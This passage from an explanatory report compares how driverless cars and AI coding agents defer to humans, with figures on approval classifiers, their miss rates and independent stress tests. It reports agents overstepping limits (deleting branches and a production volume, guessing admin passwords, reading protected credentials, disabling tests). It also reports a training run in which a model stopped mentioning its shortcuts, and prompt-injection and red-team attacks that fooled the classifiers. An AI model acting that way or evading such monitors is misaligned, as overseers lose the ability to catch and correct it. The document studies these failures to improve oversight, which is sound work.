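Delay also increases the harm from each referral. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to every referral, but a car waiting for help obstructs traffic the whole time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an analysis noting that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

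Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should improve the cars' assessments as well as reduce the number of requests, because a district-wide outage helps explain why a light is dark. But police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that Saturday, and it would be wrong for a car to treat those as ordinary four-way stops. With fewer requests, the cars have to detect the officers without human help.

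To handle a surge in requests, Zoox says that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Aurora (2026) requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no one answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This is probably easier on a motorway with a wide shoulder than at a crowded city junction.

### Austin: a question answered wrongly

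Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. During the 2025/2026 school year, Austin's school district reported multiple cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

About a month later, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles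 also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. No crash occurred.

The car was right to consult the remote worker. The failure came afterwards, and the NTSB has not yet determined its cause. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) raises the possibility that the worker had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither looks very likely. The worker was in Michigan, while the licensing concern is about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Waymo says the median delay from its US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way, and the bus kept its stop arms out for much longer.

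The Senator's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's assurance is strongest for suggested paths, because a car can compare a path with what its sensors detect and reject one that runs through a cyclist. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not determine a fact with confidence, so it had much less to check the worker's answer against.

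The car could still have given its own evidence some weight. Suppose the bus is loading children in 900 of 1,000 similar situations, and workers answer correctly 95% of the time. They would wrongly answer "No" for 45 of the 900 buses that are loading and correctly answer "No" for 95 of the other 100. Almost a third of the 140 "No" answers would therefore be wrong. With these invented figures, a car that had good reason to stop should not drive on after one "No", even from a reliable worker. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such answers.

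The Austin case shows that a referral can fail, but not how often workers answer incorrectly or whether the cars in the district's other cases consulted a human. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped bus on 25 March. The NTSB's investigation of the January case was still open when the agency published its account.

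### How often the cars ask

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how often their cars call on remote staff and how often the staff's answers change what a car does. All seven declined to give a rate.

| Company | On how often cars ask | On staff |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Confidential, but the rate per mile has fallen | About 70 on duty worldwide |
| Tesla | No figure | Two centres, number of staff not given |
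| Zoox | No figure | Several US centres, number of staff not given |
| Aurora | "Varies" | Two centres, number of staff not given |
| May Mobility | Confidential | A "relatively small number" at one centre |
| Motional | No rate, only a breakdown by type | One centre, number of staff not given |
| Nuro | No figure | US centres, number of staff not given |

Only Waymo's figures allow an estimate of staffing. It has about 3,000 vehicles and roughly one worker on duty for every 43 of them, though some of the cars will be parked or charging at any time. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that a worker is on duty. Waymo treats its actual ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential.

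Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. It attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. That is plausible, but Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show whether its cars request remote help less often overall.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, which is reasonable because the total includes checks on whether a car is clean. A breakdown by type would be more useful, especially if it showed how many requests made the car wait and how many answers later turned out to be wrong. Waymo presumably has much of this information, since it already logs every interaction and reviews samples of its workers' answers for quality.

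Even complete figures on requests would not show how often cars needed help but failed to ask for it. If a fleet goes from one request every 100 miles to one every 200, the cars may have become better at driving or worse at recognising when they need help. Crash records can help distinguish the two. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. That figure would be hard to explain if its cars often failed to ask for help in situations that led to serious injuries.

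But such a record omits mistakes that hurt no one. The Waymo car that passed the bus on 12 January did not hit anyone. Cameras on the bus's stop arms photograph any vehicle that fails to stop, so they would have recorded the car even if it had never sent a request for help.

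## What AI developers report about automatic approval in coding agents

All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles request help. Two developers of coding agents have disclosed more, including estimates of how many dangerous actions their automatic approval systems let through. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode* for its coding agent, Claude Code, and in April OpenAI released *Auto-review* for its own, Codex. Both hand most approvals to an approval classifier instead of a person.

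Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked users for permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and stopped paying close attention because of the constant clicking. They could avoid the clicking by confining the agent to a restricted environment, which takes effort to configure, or by turning the requests off.

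Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. The company attributes these incidents to *overeager* behaviour, where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. It lists honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach as a separate danger. The PocketOS deletion seems to have involved both, because the agent used a token it happened to find and mistook a production volume for a staging one.

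### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode sorts the agent's tool calls (single steps, such as reading a file or running a command) into three tiers. The first tier covers reading files, searching text and anything the user's own rules allow, and these calls always go ahead. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that can do the most damage. Narrower rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive command past the classifier if the rule's author did not foresee some variant.

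The second tier consists of edits to files inside the project folder. These also skip the classifier, because developers can review them afterwards through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project, falls into the third tier and goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step, and its verdict is final. The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules for what to block, such as irreversible deletion or disabling logs, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user asked for the action.

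Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it.

Because the classifier can't read the agent's statements, its errors should be less correlated with the agent's. An agent that wrongly believes a volume belongs to staging can't pass that belief on by stating it. But the classifier also can't read output that would show the belief to be false. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

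Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the text it normally doesn't see. This made it worse at handling overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### What happens after a block

A blocked action usually goes back to the agent rather than to a person, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry, which is much less disruptive than interrupting the user.

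It also means that a person is consulted only after a certain number of blocks. When the classifier wrongly allows a harmful action, the count doesn't go up, so these errors would never lead to a person being consulted, however many there were. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit, since there was no user to ask. By November, according to Anthropic, the agent in such a run kept working without the blocked action.

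### The first miss rates

Anthropic published these results with the design:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage is meant to remove false alarms, and it cut them from about 850 per 10,000 calls to about 40. But of the 52 real overeager actions, it also allowed about five that the first stage had caught.

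A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic test is much larger, but it covers only data leaks, and its invented cases may not resemble those that real agents produce.

The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed. If the actions people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, its recall in ordinary use is lower than 83%.

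These percentages also don't measure how many dangerous actions go ahead, because that depends on how often agents attempt them. If one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would block about eight dangerous ones, miss about two and block 40 harmless ones. Someone who read the log of blocks would find five false alarms for every correct block and might conclude that the classifier is too strict. The log would not include the two misses, which would be among the 9,952 calls that the classifier allowed.

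Anthropic says the 17% implies that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. The company advises against using it as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to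 the new action.

This differs from the failure at PocketOS, where the agent was apparently wrong about what it was deleting. A classifier better at recognising destructive commands would not have prevented most of these misses. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic has since tightened the rules on what counts as consent. It says a user must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and no approval can lift certain blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside. The model still has some discretion because it must apply these rules to ordinary conversation.

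A prohibition that a user states in conversation can also be lost. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the conversation each time and keeps no separate record, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses the earlier part of a long session. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw seems to have been lost in the same way. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

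### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking permission, but can't use the internet. It must request permission to do anything outside the sandbox, and Auto-review sends most of these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automatic review with figures from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Coverage, the share of actions that did not lead to Codex stopping for the user, was therefore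 99.97%. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it sees user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. It therefore has a better chance than the classifier of finding out that a volume is in use, but is also more exposed to a confident but mistaken account from the agent.

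Codex also returns denials to the agent. It stops after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. On synthetic prompt injections, which use text written to take over the agent, its recall was 99.3% for running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Recall fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to need blocking. On the hard part of a test called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%, but the reviewer got credit for a run if it would have rejected any action in it, even if it allowed others.

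OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. The different cases may explain the entire gap, so the lower rate doesn't show that Auto-review is safer. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Anthropic had only 52 cases for the same reason.

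OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues themselves complain that people approve commands without understanding them, so the reviewer may have repeated some users' mistakes.

The recall figures don't cover the 9,280 actions that never reached the reviewer. The sandbox limits the harm these actions can do, but the agent can still damage files in the folder it is allowed to edit. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or submit a request that looks harmless. They report that their testers also found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI revised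 a review check for its coding agents after two internal runs that nothing had stopped automatically.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for customers on one business plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps, and by November auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI has been more cautious. Its Chinese documentation page on permissions, *权限*, recommends that users start with manual approval, and they have to enable Auto-review themselves.

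Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by citing existing user behavior: users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. People evidently do refuse when a request is worth their attention, although a plan is also easier to disagree with than a single command.

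Outsiders have misled such classifiers. The British safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

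The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that the classifier improved in general and did not just learn particular examples. The remedy also makes sense, because software can look up whether a repository is public, so the answer doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But 7% is the miss rate on attacks that people designed to succeed, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the rate in real use. The August announcement has no new result for real overeager actions, so the 17% from March, with its wide margin of error, is still the closest available estimate for them.

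The announcement also cites a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. This is weaker evidence for Anthropic's classifier than it sounds, because the underlying models differ so much. With the checks off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, less than one in 720, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol without checks was 19.03%, which Auto-review and the sandbox together cut by more than two thirds.

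In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) responds to the announcement. He agrees that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's study with 1,053 paid testers. He also wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

### Comparing flagged sessions

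The most direct evidence about harm in real use comes from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

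Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These numbers are consistent with the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but they can't establish it because sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on production systems, where serious harm is easier to cause.

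The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which caused serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be the published 6.3% and 2.4%. The real numbers may be very different, and the bias could even run the other way. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing the number of flagged sessions and total sessions for each mode.

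Both figures omit harmful sessions that the safety systems failed to flag. Estimating their number would require also grading a random sample of unflagged sessions.

### How often the agent stops to ask

An approval classifier checks what an agent is about to do. The agent can also stop on its own because it is unsure what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

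A model sorted the stops by reason. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. The PocketOS agent met a credential problem and looked for another token, so at least some agents, in some situations, do not always ask the user at that point.

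Anthropic takes the rise with complexity as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A long task also has more points at which a question could arise, so an agent that asked at random might show a similar pattern. As with the driverless cars, the data omit questions that the agent should have asked but didn't.

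In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some form in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks.

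These figures date from before auto mode. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The classifier can't fully replace these questions, because it checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, and a misunderstanding may lead to an action that is neither. For example, if an agent changes the wrong one of two pricing formulas, the edit is inside the project folder, so it goes ahead without review.

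## Independent tests of approval classifiers and of agents that should ask

Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without review, and the first outside test of the system found that the agent made many unauthorised changes this way. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale jobs on a computing cluster. The user's general goal was clear, but many requests were vague about the exact target. For instance, a request to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only one job, but the cluster also holds others with very similar names. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request authorised.

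The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe by this standard. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| | All actions | File edits (never classified) | Classified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 253 | 93 | 160 |
| Unsafe | 142 | 51 | 91 |
| Unsafe but allowed | 115 | 51 | 64 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 100% | 70.3% |
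| Safe actions blocked | 19.8% | 0% | 31.9% |

The classifier never checked the file edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Even a flawless classifier would therefore have left a miss rate of 36% (51 of 142).

Nearly all the unsafe edits came from tasks that involved deleting old files from cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the command-line tool for this, it opened the file that listed the stored objects and removed the entries itself. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, since the agent just used the tool it had. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The test environment kept its records in the project folder and counted an edited record as a deleted object. Editing a local list normally wouldn't affect real cloud storage. But some companies keep server settings in project files and apply changes automatically, so an unreviewed edit there can do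 real damage.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It doesn't receive the tools' output, so it has no information about who owns a job, and a command that cancels a colleague's job looks like routine work. Ji and colleagues suspect that it responds more to how many targets a command has than to whether the user authorised them. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% when the same model ran with no permission checks.

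### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on real actions that somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote their requests so that authorised and unauthorised targets would be closely related, and they also counted edits that bypass the classifier. Without those edits, their miss rate is still 70.3%, but a difference in difficulty could explain the gap. A classifier that misses 10% of blatant violations and 70% of subtle ones would miss about 17% overall if 12% of the violations were subtle, and 70% if all of them were.

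Neither figure is therefore the miss rate in ordinary use, as Ji and colleagues say when they present their result as a stress test. They ran each request once and had another model, Claude Opus, judge the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results date from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings.

Both studies could judge only actions that an agent happened to attempt. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead presented permission systems with calls that a task did not need, which can expose permissions that no agent has used yet. They generated 10,471 test questions from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Auto mode allowed this but blocked changes to 0 or 0.01, while Progent, another permission system,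 allowed all three. The method worked less well on auto mode than on the other systems because Claude sometimes would not propose the call, which left the classifier with nothing to judge.

When Sharma and colleagues used the user's message to tell the model to make each call, auto mode allowed every call. So they had to put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. That result fits Anthropic's finding that most of the classifier's misses came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

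### One command, two workspaces

A classifier can also miss danger that the command itself doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs "make clean" to remove old build files. The command carries out whatever steps the project's Makefile lists under "clean". Those steps might delete a folder of temporary files in one workspace and the source code and its history in another, and an approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

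The test uses 102 dangerous tasks built from 13 small projects. In each one, the user asks for something ordinary, such as deploying the project, and tells the agent which tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless, so blocking the command in the twin is always a mistake.

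Their own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate model receives a short report of these effects together with the conversation. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

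| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | |
| Auto mode (substitute classifier model) | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver, no report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver, predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver, observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and its harmless counterpart equally often, so its blocks appeared unrelated to the danger. Without the report, Caper's approver prevented much more harm, but only by treating nearly everything as suspicious. Predicting the effects from the code prevented still more harm but left the false-block rate at 61.8%. The predictor couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every harmless one. Observing the effects reduced the false-block rate to 1.0%.

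Wu and colleagues got the 62.7% using Anthropic's program and rules, but they ran the classifier on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so it isn't a measurement of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. With only 102 tasks, the difference from 71.6% could also be due to chance. The comparison with Caper is much firmer. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept both models the same, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A stronger classifier might block more, but it still couldn't tell a dangerous task from its twin if given only the request and the command.

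Every dangerous task in this set hides the harm inside a tool, which is presumably rare in ordinary work. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring rules to remove false positives, but Caper also came first under the original rules.

The tests also included YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 runs, and 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. The agent had accurate information in every run, but it also had to decide for itself whether anything had gone wrong.

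### What a trial run can't show

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes to local files, but it can't recall a request that has already reached another company's server, so Caper has to turn off or restrict network access. The PocketOS deletion was such a request. Caper could have reported an attempt to contact Railway, and perhaps the file that the token came from, which might well have been enough to get the request blocked. But nothing in the sandbox would have shown that the volume held a production database.

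Caper also checks only shell commands, so the unsafe file edits in the test by Ji and colleagues would still have gone through. A program may behave differently the second time it runs, and a malicious one may detect the sandbox or delay its harmful step. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

The approver still has to judge whether an effect is acceptable. When a weaker model was the approver, a report of observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it. Time and cost are smaller obstacles. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the report, and the average cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

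### Acting when there is nothing to do

Approval systems would matter less if agents reliably held back on their own. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some agents changed the code even after establishing that the bug was gone.

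The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered this to 47.5%. When the instructions also said it could stop if there was nothing to fix, the rate rose to 88.5%. Letting the model reason for longer had no significant effect.

But the best instruction also made agents too passive. In another test, the code contained a failed fix, so the bug was still there. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these cases with the plain bug report and in 93.6% with the instruction. The instruction did no measurable harm on ordinary unfixed bugs, so the model could handle clear cases. It mostly made the model more likely to stop, without making it better at telling a real fix from a bad one. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test whether agents would ask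 a person, but an agent that doesn't notice its task is pointless has no reason to ask about it.

### Questions about names but not about danger

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the questions that coding agents asked. They tested five combinations of agent program and model on 2,208 prompts for 69 maintenance tasks, with approval requests switched off. The prompts varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or production system.

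Agents asked a clarifying question in anywhere from 1.7% of runs, for DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode program, to 44.5%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. A quarter of the prompts identified the target exactly, so asking in every run would not have been ideal. Still, the agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they should have, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted at all.

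Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not nearly often enough. When they acted, they were right 67.9% of the time on prompts that named the target exactly and 8.6% of the time on the vaguest prompts.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This conflicts with the theory of deferral, in which a more harmful error justifies a referral at a lower chance of error. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, an ambiguous target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while a dangerous action with a definite target does not. That explanation fits PocketOS, where the agent had one particular volume in mind and so had no ambiguity to ask about.

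The program a model runs in also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. Most of the models in this test were small, so the strongest current models may well ask more.

### Agents that are stuck

In a later benchmark, *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an explicit way to ask. They took ordinary repair tasks and introduced faults that only outside help could clear, such as a read-only source folder. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. Eight models reached this point in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. The models then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

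The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro handed the problem over in 93.7% of runs, but Qwen3-Coder 30B did so in 19.7%.

Some agents had tried to get around the obstacle by guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials or disabling tests. Every such attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck. Among runs that reached that point, the share that included such an attempt fell from 3.89% to 0.68% with the new tool. The PocketOS agent's use of a token it happened to find looks like the same behaviour.

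A small drawback of the tool was that, in ten runs, an agent handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if the agent had kept trying. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tried a rule-based monitor with Qwen3-Coder 30B. It looks for patterns of errors in the log and reminds the agent to consider what it can still do. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. Because it relies on recorded errors, it works even if the model hasn't drawn the right conclusion from them.

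These results are encouraging for stuck agents, which receive one error message after another. The results probably don't carry over to silent misses. If an agent deletes the wrong volume, it receives a message that the deletion succeeded, so there is no error for the agent or a monitor of this kind to react to.

### Learning from a developer's approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when a particular developer wants to be consulted. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, scores each proposed change on 13 features, such as its size and how often the developer has refused similar changes. Fixed rules override the score.

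One test compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks, using an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer. Another model judged that four of the 11 changes needed a check-in. Hedwig caught all four and asked unnecessarily about two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, caught two and made no unnecessary requests. Eleven changes are far too few to rank the two systems, but the two that Claude Code missed were of a type its instructions explicitly required it to submit for review. This is another case in which a written rule did not reliably trigger a check-in.

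Learning from approvals has its own risk, because a system could mistake a user's inattention for trust and then ask even less. In the test, Shukla and colleagues had Hedwig treat an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users passed that mark partly through inattention.

### When the reasoning stops mentioning the shortcut

A trigger can also read what a model writes while it works and refer the case if the text mentions something suspicious. Training can undermine this. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

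Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

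A trigger that fires whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut could have caught at most 88.8% of shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. An operator who tracked only the mentions would conclude that the model had improved.

This was one small run that did not feed into any product, and it concerned shortcuts in training, so the effect on a deployed agent could be larger or smaller. But a company could easily create the same pressure by accident. If it trains an agent to avoid reasoning that sets off its trigger, the agent may learn to leave out the flagged words and take the same actions. The model in Google's run still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so written reasoning is still worth reading, especially if nobody trains against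 it. It is much less useful for catching honest mistakes, because the agent will describe the action as routine.

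## Experiments with the people who are consulted

Letting an agent act without review does damage only if a reviewer would have noticed the mistake instead of clicking "approve". The worked example at the start assumed that reviewers stop half of the harmful actions they see. In experiments, people do far worse than that on some tasks and much better on others.

### Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers

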